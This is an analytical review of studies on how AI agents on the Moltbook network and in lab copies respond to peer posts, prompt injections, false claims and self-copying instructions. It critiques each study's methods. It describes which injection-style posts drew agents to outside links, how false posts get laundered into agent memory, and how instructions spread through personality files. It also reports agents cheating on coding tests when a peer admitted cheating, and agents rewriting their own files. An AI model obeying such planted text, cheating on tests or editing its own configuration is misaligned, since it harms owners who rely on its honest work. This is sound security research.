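Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested peer influence directly in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* To test the effect of votes, they took the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring of ten consecutive posts by an agent, then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved closer in meaning to the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. On average the later posts did neither, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

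To test the effect of contact, the study compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote after. If commenting had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been more similar to the post it commented on. They were not, and using random posts from the same day instead gave much the same result.

The result for votes may reflect Moltbook's checklist more than agents' openness to influence. This study is dated 19 February, and until March the checklist had no step for checking responses to an agent's own posts. Agents may not have learned from their scores because they never looked at them.

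The contact test could easily miss a brief effect. Suppose an agent's posts usually have a similarity of 0.2 to the post it comments on, but right after commenting it writes one near-copy with a similarity of 1. The average over 20 posts would rise by only 0.04. A full comparison also needs 40 posts from one agent, while the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven, so the test is weighted towards the busiest accounts. Scripts or people may have controlled many of those accounts. Other agents' posts couldn't have influenced an account that published from a script without reading the feed. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents with little autonomy may form a society of their operators, not of agents.

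Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion about votes, reading their results as a sign that rewards encourage posting. For each agent, they measured the share of posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% among the most popular agents and about 35% among agents in the middle of the ranking.

Chance explains much of the pattern. If each of an agent's *n* posts is equally likely to be its most popular, then on average (*n* − 1)/(2*n*) of its posts come after that one. That share is a third for an agent with three posts and nearly half for an agent with many. Only the most popular agents clearly exceed the share expected by chance, and their early posts had longer to collect votes.

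Feng and colleagues also report that agents drifted from their stated personas after their most upvoted post. Across 9,214 agents, the average similarity between posts and persona fell from 0.345 before that post to 0.256 after it, and it fell for 71% of them. But similarity was also falling over time, from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by the seventh in another part of the study. New agents often introduce themselves, which would make their first posts unusually close to their personas. Minting posts, which are unrelated to any agent's persona, made up 57.2% of the data. Feng and colleagues didn't repeat the calculation around a randomly chosen post, which would have shown how much of the drift happens without a reward.

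There is better evidence that agents respond to one another in the moment, which they can do without any lasting change in what they write. Feng and colleagues found that when minting posts flooded the site, 886 posts in communities devoted to other subjects discussed them, and 305 of these were complaints. They also found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts, though a subject that provokes anger could produce both the hostile posts and the hostile comments.

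### Comparing the three

Other agents seem to have had little influence on the usual content and style of an agent's posts compared with files from the owner and the platform. A new personality file produced large differences within a week, while Li and colleagues detected none from contact with other agents. Platform files and limits mainly affected how often agents acted, although the evidence for this is less clear. Owners had much more influence through explicit settings than through any habits their agents picked up from them.

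The way agents run makes this ranking plausible. OpenClaw loads the owner's files in every session, and the agent sees Moltbook's checklist on every visit. It usually sees a post only once, among dozens of others, and most posts contain no request to change anything.

The ranking may not hold for single actions, because these studies measured topics, style, posting and votes, and none tracked whether an agent obeyed an instruction in a post. An agent could open a dangerous link because a post told it to and still write about the same topics in the same style.

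### Why a weak average can hide a strong post

Suppose one post in 1,000 gets an agent to do exactly what it says, and the other 999 have no effect. A study that averaged over all posts would find almost no effect, but an agent that read 100 new posts a day would come across one that works about every ten days. Since an attacker can keep trying, the average effect is a poor measure of the risk.

Averages can also hide differences between models. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents in teams and gave them coding tasks they couldn't complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In some teams, a scripted teammate said it had cheated to pass its own test and that everyone did so. In others, it said it had left the test failing and reported the problem, and in the rest it said nothing. The experiment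 took place in a laboratory, not on Moltbook, but it assigned peers at random, which no study of the live site has done.

Agents cheated in 62.9% of cases when the teammate was silent, slightly less than the 66.2% when it admitted cheating. With an honest teammate, they cheated in 55.7%. But the seven models differed greatly. In earlier work by Ozer and colleagues, two of them had never cheated on such tasks and one always had. The researchers conclude that peers mattered only for models that didn't already have a firm tendency to cheat or not to cheat.

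Their statistics show the same thing. The overall percentages imply that a cheating teammate raised the odds of cheating by a factor of about 1.16, but the paper's estimate is 1.96. The higher figure presumably comes from comparing similar cases, such as the same model with and without the teammate's message, so that models which never change don't dilute the result. Researchers can't easily make that comparison on Moltbook, because its public data rarely show which model an agent uses. Only 1.5% of the agents in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data named a model in their bios.

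A single post can also have a lasting effect if it persuades an agent to edit one of the owner's files. OpenClaw's default personality file allows the agent to edit it, with only a request to tell the user. Wilson and colleagues tried to block such edits during their experiment because they knew of agents whose personalities had drifted after the agents rewrote their own files.

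## A live test of whether agents follow links in posts

In February 2026, Zenity Labs tested whether posts on Moltbook could get agents to act outside the site. Its researchers published posts linking to a harmless web page on their own server and logged every visit. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses. The log gave the researchers their own record of activity outside Moltbook, whereas votes and comments stay on the site and scripts produce many of them.

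Zenity Labs is the research arm of a company that sells security software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents are easy to influence. The researchers, Stav Cohen and João Donato, published their account on Zenity Labs' site on 18 February. They are frank about some of the practical difficulties but leave out several numbers readers need to judge the result.

### The bench test

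Cohen and Donato started on the live site with one handwritten post in the style of a prompt injection. It got five upvotes, several comments and the first visits to their page. A modified version got no votes or comments. They couldn't tell whether the wording or the timing made the difference, because new posts dropped out of the feed within minutes and Moltbook suspends accounts that publish the same text twice.

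They therefore moved the test to their own server. They saved copies of Moltbook's list of newest posts, replaced one post in each copy with one of their own, and had test agents read the copies. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, which seemed popular with OpenClaw owners. For each post, the researchers noted whether the agent ignored it, voted for it, commented on it or opened its link.

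The agents mostly ignored simple prompt injections. They skipped or even downvoted posts that looked like spam or pushed hard for engagement, and posts in languages other than English did much worse. Narrative posts, in which the author described looking into something and finding a result, did well, as did posts that ended with an open question and posts about agents' settings, heartbeats and skills. Zenity Labs suspects that posts on those last topics worked because they used terms already in an agent's context. That is plausible, since OpenClaw's and Moltbook's files are full of these terms, but Zenity Labs doesn't mention comparing the same post with and without them.

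It also doesn't report how many times each post was run, or give separate results for the three models or the four possible responses. A post that "did well" may have drawn many comments and few visits. The copied feeds may also have helped, because any readable post about agents' settings would stand out among the cryptocurrency spam.

The finding on crude injections is the easiest to believe because it agrees with larger tests. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), blunt commands to override an agent's rules succeeded in 3.4% of 50,086 submissions, or about 1,700 times. Attackers can therefore still benefit from repeating a type of attack that agents mostly ignore.

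### The live campaign

The researchers wrote varied posts about coordination between agents and worked the link into the text. They published most of them in the general community and a few in smaller ones. One post received 19 comments and 35 upvotes, 14 of which came from Zenity Labs' own accounts. The researchers don't report how many posts they published in total.

The visits came from more than 70 countries, but the spread was very uneven. The United States had 468 addresses, followed by Germany with 72 and the United Kingdom with 33. The 14 countries Zenity Labs lists had 828 addresses between them. If the total was close to 1,000, the remaining countries averaged about three each. An address gives the location of the machine that made the request, which may be a rented server far from the agent's owner.

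An undated product page by Zenity, the parent company, gives lower figures for the same campaign, over 900 addresses and over 1,400 requests, without explaining the difference. The lower figures may be an earlier count, since the page links to an "up to date" map of the visits. But the page also links to the full account with the higher figures, so whoever last edited it could have updated them. Zenity may instead have removed some doubtful visits. The gap is only about 10% and matters much less than who the visitors were.

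### Who made the visits

According to Zenity Labs, each visit came from an agent that had fetched the post, processed it and decided to follow the link. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* repeated this claim. A server log shows only that some machine requested the page after finding the link.

Zenity Labs counted only requests to the links in its posts, so its total excludes visits to its public map of the results. But anyone can read Moltbook on the web, so some of the requests could have come from people who clicked the links or from crawlers, which are programs that follow links to collect pages. Zenity Labs doesn't say whether it tried to exclude either.

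Some visitors may have been agents with a different job, such as security auditing. MolTrust's *We Scanned 50 Agent Endpoints* (2026) describes an automated security auditor that in one weekly run examined 50 Moltbook posts and, despite the title, only seven live web addresses it had found through the network. A program like this might open a link because it looks suspicious.

Hundreds of addresses can also belong to a few crawler operators rather than to hundreds of independent visitors. The company Data Nexus (2026) logs automated visits to its own website. Of the 155,162 requests it had counted by 1 December, 135,296 came from crawlers collecting training data. Eight operators sent all of these, from 493 addresses. One company's website is a poor guide to Moltbook, and these crawlers had 106 days to visit, while Zenity Labs' campaign lasted less than a week.

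Counting addresses can also miss agents, because several agents on one home network or rented server may share an address. Moltbook's exposed database listed an average of 88 agents per owner. A single agent on a laptop, however, may be counted more than once, because its address may change whenever its owner changes networks.

Zenity Labs calls its figure a lower bound on the number of active agents, because many agents must have missed the posts. That is a good reason to think the true number was higher, but a lower bound also requires that every visitor counted was an agent. Zenity Labs also reports over 1,000 agents in its summary but "hundreds" in its conclusion. Many of the visitors probably were agents, since the posts drew comments and the researchers had chosen a style that worked on their own test agents, but the published figures don't show what share.

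### How many agents saw the posts

Zenity Labs couldn't calculate a compliance rate (the number of agents that opened the link divided by the number that saw it) because it couldn't count how many agents saw the link. Moltbook's operators may be able to count how many agents fetched a post.

The share of agents that a single post reaches is already very uncertain. If agents check the site every 30 minutes at evenly spread times, a post that stays among the newest 15 for *m* minutes reaches *m*/30 of them. Zenity Labs' lower estimate of that time, under a minute, would mean that at most one agent in 30 fetched the post, while its higher estimate, five to ten minutes, would mean that between a sixth and a third did.

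Estimates of the site's active population are not enough to determine the result. The table shows what it would be if each of the 1,000 addresses belonged to a different agent and every agent in a given population had seen at least one post.

| Population | Number | Share that opened a link |
|---|---|---|
| Active agents in the data of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, revised in October | about 185,000 | 0.5% |
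| Agents active on a regular schedule by mid-June (Lai and colleagues) | 30,076 | 3.3% |
| Most agents active on any one day up to 5 February (Zhang, Mei and colleagues) | 10,037 | 10.0% |

All three counts are based on posts and comments, not on reading, and the first two include agents that joined after the campaign.

The real audience could have been smaller than any of them. *The Lobster Tank*, an analysis of 199,879 posts and 335,122 interactions from Moltbook, found that daily interactions fell from 13,247 to 1,493 on 5 February and stayed low until the data ended on 20 February. The paper reports this as an 81% drop, but these figures give 89%. Part of the drop may be a gap in the data, since Zerhoudi and colleagues collected far more comments. However, they also found that the share of posts with any comment fell sharply around that date. Zenity Labs probably ran its campaign in this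 quieter period. If only 2,000 agents were reading the feed, 1,000 visitors would be half of them.

The campaign also gave each agent more than one chance to respond. An agent that sees 20 of the posts and opens each link with a probability of 1% has an 18% chance of opening at least one. Counting different visitors over several days can therefore make a rare response look common.

### Whether opening a link is compliance

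An agent that opens a link because a post asks it to has followed an instruction, but its owner may not object, since opening links is a normal part of reading. If the post includes a link without asking agents to open it, there is no instruction to follow. Zenity Labs describes its posts in both ways, saying that it placed the link naturally in the text and that it caused agents to follow its instructions.

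*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), a study of when agents decide to follow prompt injections, uses a stricter definition of compliance. An agent complies if it takes an action that changes something and that includes the attacker's identifier, such as a bank account number or an email address. A transfer to the attacker's account would count even if the agent got the subject line wrong. Fetching a page normally changes nothing, so Zenity Labs recorded no compliance by this standard, and could not have, because it deliberately asked for nothing harmful.

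Zenity Labs argues that an attacker could have used the same mechanism to deliver much worse instructions. The argument has some merit, because when an agent visits a page, the page's owner learns that an agent is active at a certain address, and the agent takes a new page of untrusted text into its context. The owner can rewrite that text at any time, and Moltbook has no control over it. Zenity Labs had earlier shown that an injection could give an attacker lasting access to a computer running OpenClaw.

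But the campaign didn't combine these steps. An agent can open a page because of its subject and then refuse to run a command it finds there. The bench test gives some reason to expect this, since the agents that responded to narrative posts mostly ignored crude injections. The account's title uses the word "botnet", which normally means a group of computers under someone else's control, but Zenity Labs didn't control any of its visitors. The campaign showed that posts can draw agents to an outside page, which gives an attacker another chance to mislead them.

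Zenity Labs also reports that other agents began publishing variations of its posts. It links to three examples but gives no total and doesn't say whether the variations kept the tracked link. If they did, some of the visits may have come from posts that Zenity Labs didn't write. Its product page says that agents published the variations "independently", but a spammer's script that copies popular posts would produce the same pattern. Agents may also have passed the idea on themselves. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) got ideas to spread between agents in laboratory tests, though how well the ideas spread depended on the model and its existing instructions.

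### Other tests on live agents

No later live test with server logs has turned up on Moltbook or a similar network. A few smaller tests and one real spam campaign, all from the first weeks of 2026, give some idea of how agents respond when a post asks them to do more than follow a link.

On 9 February 2026, the security company Tenable, which sells products for finding and managing AI agents, published *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*. In it, a Tenable researcher describes registering a few accounts and posting by hand. The first post drew no response, and the second drew three replies, all spam. Repeated invitations to an interview eventually drew what seemed to be genuine answers, some of which included owners' names and details of their lives. The researcher also asked agents for information about their computers and tried to get them to run a command. These attempts had "minimal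 success" but did yield some information.

Tenable gives no counts, and its few posts appeared in the same crowded feed as Zenity Labs' posts. The results are consistent with the idea that agents talk and read more readily than they run commands for strangers, but the test was too small to establish this. Tenable's researcher also found no easy way to tell agents from scripts or from people posing as agents.

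The spam campaign by the account thehackerman was an unplanned test of disguised commands. *The Lobster Tank* found that 1,883 of the account's posts, each with a hidden request for an upvote, received an average of 0.2 upvotes, compared with 3.8 for the whole site. It concludes that injecting these requests was less effective than posting normally.

The comparison is biased against the injection for two reasons. Posts from the site's first nine days, which include the campaign, averaged only 2.5 upvotes, and the visible part of each injection post was the same short greeting, which would probably have earned few votes anyway. A fair comparison would use identical greetings without the hidden request. An average of 0.2 upvotes still adds up to about 377 votes, and the data can't show whether any came from agents that obeyed. But it seems clear that the request didn't work on most agents that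 read it, unless very few read it.

Before Moltbook opened, Jamieson O'Reilly, who later found the exposed database, tested the public directory of OpenClaw skills. The Stack reports that he uploaded a skill with a harmless backdoor and inflated its download count until it topped the chart. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. The test shows that false popularity can mislead agents' owners, but it provides little evidence about how agents behave, because people chose to download the skill.

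All these results come from an early version of Moltbook. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook introduced the puzzle for new posts and the new checklist for each visit in the two weeks after Zenity Labs published its account. Both changes could have affected what agents read and how they responded. Newer models may also respond differently.

### What a stronger field test would record

A better test could use the same harmless link in every post and vary the text around it. Some posts would only mention the link and others would ask readers to open it, with the version chosen at random for each posting time. If both versions drew the same number of visits, the agents were probably opening the link as part of reading the post, not because it asked them to.

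*Silent Egress* (2026), a laboratory study of agents that leak data after reading a web page, used harmless pages as a control. The agent never contacted the attacker's address in 120 runs with these pages, so the true rate is probably below 2.5%. But the control was weak, because the harmless pages presumably didn't contain that address, which left the agent little chance of contacting it. On Moltbook, the control post would have to contain the link.

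Researchers could estimate how much of the traffic comes from crawlers by putting a different link in an old post that agents' usual feed requests no longer return. They could also publish how soon each visit followed its post, since agents on a half-hour timer should arrive while the post is still in the feed, whereas crawlers may come days later. They could also publish what software each visitor claimed to be, because many crawlers identify themselves, although the claim can be false.

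Testing for obedience would require a harmless action that an agent wouldn't take just by reading, such as sending the page a particular word. The researchers would also need to know what the agent understood its task to be. Zenity advises companies to record most of this, including what triggered the agent, which tool it used and with what input, what the tool returned, and whether the final action matched the user's intent. Zenity Labs couldn't collect these records from strangers' computers.

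The live test also didn't have those strangers' consent. Zhang and colleagues, who studied OpenClaw's heartbeat, chose not to experiment on the live site because that would have exposed real agents to manipulated posts, and because other users' activity and changes to the site would have made the results harder to interpret. Researchers could instead recruit owners who agree to share their agents' logs. They would then know how many agents had seen each post and what each did next, although owners who volunteer for a security study may be more careful than most.

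## Laboratory tests of how posts affect later work for the owner

To find out whether a false post affects an agent's later work for its owner, a researcher has to control what the agent reads, see what it saves and then ask it a question. Zhang and colleagues did this in March 2026 on a private copy of Moltbook. Their posts made misleading claims but gave the agents no instructions, so the study tested whether agents rely on what they read in posts and did not test whether they follow instructions there.

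### A private copy of Moltbook

The researchers built the copy, MissClaw, from Moltbook's published code. It has the same programming interface, comments, votes and rate limits as the real site, but the researchers chose every post. They gave each run a new community and reset the site between runs, so nothing from one run could affect another.

Five OpenClaw agents read the posts. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and had the same tools. They differed only in their personality files, which made them bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical.

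The researchers wrote nine posts:

- three recommended a version of real login software that has a known security flaw;
- three recommended one of two invented cryptocurrency services and left out a serious weakness in it;
- three praised academic papers that don't exist, with made-up authors and reference numbers but the names of real conferences.

Zhang and colleagues describe a chain from exposure to memory to behaviour. The agent reads a claim in a post during a heartbeat (exposure). The post stays in the session, which the heartbeat shares with the owner's chat, and the agent may later write the claim to a file (memory). The owner then asks a question related to the claim, such as which version of the software to install, and the agent answers (behaviour). A script played the owner. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, and counted an answer as misled if it recommended the flawed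 option without mentioning the risk, or cited the invented paper.

Some of the posts included advice for teams to move to a particular version, which is ordinary on a technical forum. They contained no instructions for agents to save the claim or repeat it to their owners.

### Agreement and rank

In the first experiment, the owner asked the question right after the heartbeat, in the same session. The researchers varied whether the post's author ran the community or had an ordinary account, and whether all the comments endorsed the claim or at least one raised a doubt.

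Agreement among commenters influenced agents more than the poster's rank did. A post by an ordinary account still misled many agents if all the comments supported it, while a comment expressing doubt sharply reduced the effect of a post by someone in charge. Zhang and colleagues give these results only in a chart. They point out that agreement is easier to fake than rank, because anyone can open several accounts. On Moltbook itself, the four busy accounts that Li attributes to one operator often commented on the same post within seconds of each other.

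The comparison may understate the effect of rank. In the paper's full examples, moderators wrote two of the four comments. If those comments stayed in place when an ordinary account wrote the post, the agents still saw two moderators vouching for the claim. The paper doesn't print the doubtful comments, so readers can't tell whether any of them named the security flaw. A comment that did would have given the agent a fact to act on, even if consensus had no influence.

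*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that a feed made agents' wording more alike, but a message from many sources had no reliable advantage over one from a single source when agents saw it equally often. This result may not carry over to decisions about software. Still, it is another reason to be careful about attributing MissClaw's results to consensus. Four comments that endorse a post also repeat its claim four times, and MissClaw can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of repetition.

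On MissClaw, doubt in the comments made agents noticeably harder to mislead. This suggests that peer warnings may also help on Moltbook, where nobody has measured their effect. But the MissClaw agents had read the comments, and an agent on Moltbook that fetches only a list of posts may see neither the comments that agree with a post nor those that warn about it.

### Personality and web search

Zhang and colleagues report percentages but not the number of runs. Every percentage for a single personality and type of claim is a multiple of one twelfth, so each of those groups probably had 12 runs, or four per post. The table uses that assumption to convert the percentages to numbers of runs. It covers only posts that had both an author in charge and unanimous comments.

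| Personality | Software (of 12) | Finance (of 12) | Papers (of 12) | All misled (of 36) | All misled, with web search (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 (61.1%) | 22 (61.1%) |
| Cheerful | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 (58.3%) | 19 (52.8%) |
| Curious | 7 | 5 | 6 | 18 (50.0%) | 18 (50.0%) |
| Wise | 7 | 5 | 6 | 18 (50.0%) | 17 (47.2%) |
| Skeptical | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 (16.7%) | 4 (11.1%) |

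Only the skeptical agent clearly differed from the others. The bold and wise agents differed by four runs in 36, which could easily be chance. This is surprising, since the bold agent's file included instructions to brush warnings aside and the wise agent's included instructions to consider claims from several angles. The wise agent's thoughtful manner seems to have given it little protection.

The skeptical agent's file was much more specific. It instructed the agent to ask for sources and to answer popular opinions by saying that wide belief doesn't make something true. The posts relied on this kind of social proof, so the agent's instructions fitted the test. An owner could easily add similar lines to a personality file, though they might make the agent tiresome in other conversations. None of the five agents used OpenClaw's default file, so the study has no figure for owners who never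 changed it.

Web search barely helped. The posts misled the five agents in 85 of 180 runs without it and in 80 with it. Public advisories listed the security flaws, yet the number of runs in which posts misled agents about software fell only from 33 to 31. For the invented papers, the number fell from 23 to 16. For the financial services, it rose from 29 to 33, an increase small enough to be chance. The agents could choose whether to search, and the paper doesn't report how often they did.

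### From the session into memory

The next experiment tested whether a claim could outlast the session. The agents again read a single post with an author in charge and unanimous comments, then did some unrelated tasks. In most conditions, the owner then asked the agent to save its notes. Finally, the researchers asked the question in a new session, without mentioning the forum.

The mildest request to save was a casual hint to jot down anything interesting, and the strongest was an explicit request to review the whole session and save useful findings in MEMORY.md, the agent's long-term notes. A further experiment repeated these tests with one false post in a feed of 20. In that experiment, the percentages for each type of claim are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 45 runs per condition, one for each pairing of five agents with nine posts.

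| Owner's request (runs of 45) | Single post: stored | Single post: misled | Single post: misled, with search | Feed: stored | Feed: misled | Feed: misled, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual hint | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Polite request | 18 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Direct instruction | 29 | 19 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Explicit review | 41 | 34 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 5 |

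With the explicit review, agents stored the claim in 41 of 45 runs (91.1%) and later gave a misled answer in 34 (75.6%). Web search reduced misled answers to 19 (42.2%).

The row with no request is a control. Those agents had read the same posts, but after the session ended they never recommended the flawed option or cited an invented paper. The misled answers in the other rows therefore came from what the agents had saved, not from a general tendency to recommend old software or risky investments.

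The explicit review is also the least natural of the requests. In it, the owner names the file and tells the agent to go through everything in the session, including what it read in the background. Owners probably say something closer to the polite request, in which the owner asks the agent to save what it has learned today. The polite request led to 18 stored claims and 11 misled answers, about one run in four. The owner making it did not know that what the agent had learned that day included a stranger's post.

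For the financial services, search in a new session cut misled answers after an explicit review from 11 of 15 to 3, but it made no difference when the post was still in the session. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps an agent that had only a brief note looked the service up, found no trace of it and became cautious, while an agent in the original session didn't search because it already had the whole discussion.

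### How a claim loses its source

An agent sees a post with its author, community and comments, but the note it writes may contain only the claim. Zhang and colleagues call this source laundering, and compare it to how people often remember a statement after forgetting where they heard it or why they doubted it.

Where the agent saves the note matters. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, reports that the agent keeps daily notes in dated files and has instructions to read the two most recent when a session starts. A claim in a daily note therefore drops out of this routine reading after a few days, though the agent may still find it by searching its files. OpenClaw puts MEMORY.md into the system prompt. A claim saved there appears alongside the owner's standing instructions, even though the original post arrived as tool output, which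 has no authority in OpenAI's ranking.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that agents trust a claim more often when they have it only in their own notes than when they can still see who posted it, though the paper doesn't make this comparison. When the post was still in the session, it misled agents in 47% of runs without web search. After an explicit review and a fresh start, agents gave a misled answer in 76% of runs. Among the runs that had stored the claim, the figure was 83% (34 of 41), assuming that all the misled answers came from those runs.

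If the notes left out the claim's source, that would explain this well. Another possible explanation is that the owner had asked for useful findings, so an agent that saved the claim had already judged it useful and may have recorded it as more certain than it first seemed. The researchers could have checked for missing sources by counting how many notes named the forum, but they report only whether the notes contained the claim.

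One remedy would be to save a claim only if a second source supports it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) studied memory shared by several agents and found that checks based on agreement, consistency or source authority each let some falsehoods reach the final answer. Whether a claim was admitted to memory depended more on the form of the second source than on whether the claim was true, even when one source was a perfect copy of the other. This would be a serious problem on Moltbook, where about half the comments in one large sample were exact duplicates.

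### One false post among twenty

Agents normally read more than one post when they visit a social network. In the feed experiment, the false post appeared among 19 harmless ones, and more posts arrived during the run. OpenClaw could also trim old material from the session to save space.

Both changes made the claim much less likely to persist. After an explicit review, agents stored it in 13 of 45 runs (28.9%) and gave a misled answer in 8 (17.8%), which fell to 5 with web search. Nine of the 13 stored claims were about financial services. After a polite request, agents stored the claim in 8 runs and gave a misled answer in 5.

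Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stored claim also affected later answers less reliably in this setting, but the counts are too small to establish that. The share of stored claims that led to a misled answer fell from 34 of 41 to 8 of 13, a gap that could arise by chance. The direct instruction led to fewer stored claims than the polite request (6 against 8), which is hard to explain except as noise.

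If the runs were independent, 8 misled answers in 45 would be consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 31%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same nine posts and five agents appear in every condition. It is still fairly safe to conclude that a false post has some effect when it appears among other posts, but much less than when it appears alone.

These rates also come from runs in which the owner always went on to ask about the subject of the false post. Most owners will never ask about most of what their agents read, so the chance that a particular post harms a particular owner is far below 17.8%, though one post can reach many agents.

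### What the experiments leave open

Claude Haiku 4.5 may not be typical, since Papadopoulos and colleagues chose it as one of the two main models for their own experiments partly because it was relatively easy to influence. OpenClaw has changed since the January version used in the study, and owners can now run heartbeats in a separate session.

Using Haiku 4.5 as the judge is a smaller concern. An agent and a judge that run on the same model may miss the same things, but most answers were easy to classify because they named a version, a service or a paper. The researchers checked a sample by hand but don't give an error rate.

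The financial cases are harder to interpret. The agent couldn't have found the weakness in any recommended service, and each of these services was invented for the experiment. An agent that followed the only advice available made no obvious reasoning error, although a careful agent would have told its owner that the advice came from a forum. A post about one pair of services did mention that an outside firm had audited the safer one, but it played down the audit.

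Agents that were not asked to save anything stored nothing in 90 runs across the two experiments. The true rate could still be 3%, and at that rate an agent that visits a feed several times a day would soon save something without being asked. The paper includes the prompt OpenClaw uses to save automatically before it shortens a long session, but doesn't report whether any run was long enough to trigger it.

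Zhang and colleagues argue that plain misinformation is less likely than prompt injection to trigger a model's safeguards. That seems right, but they didn't test an injection for comparison. They also didn't test their proposed remedies, such as recording the source of every note and rechecking background material before the agent uses it for something sensitive. Their posts were fixed, while a real attacker could adapt to what agents say. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes a setup closer to a live network in this respect, where groups of agents produce the messages the others read.

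### False claims that outlast their author

Stronger models also accept false claims from peers. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put six agents in a network and told one to promote an invented claim. The other five were not told to favour it. The researchers used 540 claims that some made-up thing belonged to a category, for example that a certain product was a smart wristband. The claims ranged from highly plausible to impossible.

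The six agents went through ten rounds. In each round, each agent searched a shared simulated web, read messages from its neighbours, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain. It also updated a private memory. If it had accepted the claim, it published a supporting article that the others could find in the next round.

| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
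|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

The right-hand column averages results across three arrangements of who could message whom. The arrangement made little difference for most models. Larger models were no more resistant, and in the Qwen family acceptance rose from 85.0% at 8 billion parameters to 94.5% at 32 billion.

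The setup made acceptance easy because nothing on the simulated web contradicted the claims. The background pages never mentioned the invented things, so every page about them came from the promoter or from an agent that had accepted its claims. "Uncertain" was the sensible answer, but accepting a plausible new product after reading several articles about it is a fairly mild mistake. Accepting the impossible claims is more worrying, because a model could have rejected them using general knowledge, and the four Qwen models accepted them 82.4% of the time on average.

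The five agents usually reached the same verdict. When they ran on Claude Opus 5 and could all message each other, 47.2% of individual verdicts were acceptances, and the five agents unanimously accepted 45.6% of the claims, so almost every acceptance was part of a unanimous verdict. Some of this agreement must come from the messages, but the agents also shared a model and searched for the same sentence.

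Yu and colleagues tested whether agents would keep accepting a claim after its promoter was silenced. They silenced the promoter after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. They ran this test on only two small models, but it suggests that suspending an account on Moltbook would do little about what agents had already saved, unless the operators also corrected the claim.

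Corrections reduced the share of agents that accepted the claim. Without any, 84.4% accepted it at the end. A reminder to think independently, in force from the start, reduced that to 79.7%, and labels marking the original background pages as official reduced it to 83.4%. Articles refuting the claim reduced it to 57.1%, and a correction sent directly to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. The 84.4% figure matches the results for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that these tests used that model, so better models may respond differently. Moltbook's operators could send a correction to every agent through the site's instruction files.

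These agents only stated their beliefs and never did any work for an owner. But Yu and colleagues cite a case from China in which paid services published articles about a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants later recommended it.

### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

A post can also include instructions for its readers to pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied such self-copying instructions in a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw. One agent started with the instructions in its personality file and briefly exchanged messages with a second. The researchers then erased the conversation, leaving only the second agent's files, and had that agent meet a third. They used a language model to write the instructions and improve them over many attempts. Some versions called only for a harmless text file, and others for actions that would damage the owner's computer.

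Passing on the instructions is compliance, but it also depended on where the agent had saved them. An agent that had saved them in its personality file passed them on successfully in 55% of its meetings. The rate was 17% when the agent had saved them in another file, mostly because it never brought them up. OpenClaw loads the personality file into every session, but the agent has to open other files itself.

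Models differed a great deal in how susceptible they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the instructions even when they were already in its own personality file, and it warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do spread the instructions less, largely because they got distracted.

The researchers added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the personality file, which stopped the spread almost completely. They then tried more than 150 new versions against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place, and none got past the first agent it reached. General advice did far less against the false claims in Yu and colleagues' network, probably because a self-copying instruction has to include a request to pass it on, which an agent can learn to recognize, while a false claim about software looks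 much like a true one.

The instructions spread through private messages, but the same methods failed when Papadopoulos and colleagues used posts on a local copy of Moltbook. Agents trusted a social feed less than a direct message, unrelated posts distracted them, and any agent that reposted the text weakened it by rewording it. On Gemini 3 Flash, the instructions spread moderately, but only after the researchers added a script that changed an agent's files directly, as an ordinary computer virus does.

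Other teams report more successful attacks outside social feeds. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes self-copying instructions that spread across several OpenClaw installations. Microsoft found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace. But Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 struggled in a larger network, where a single malicious message could spread.

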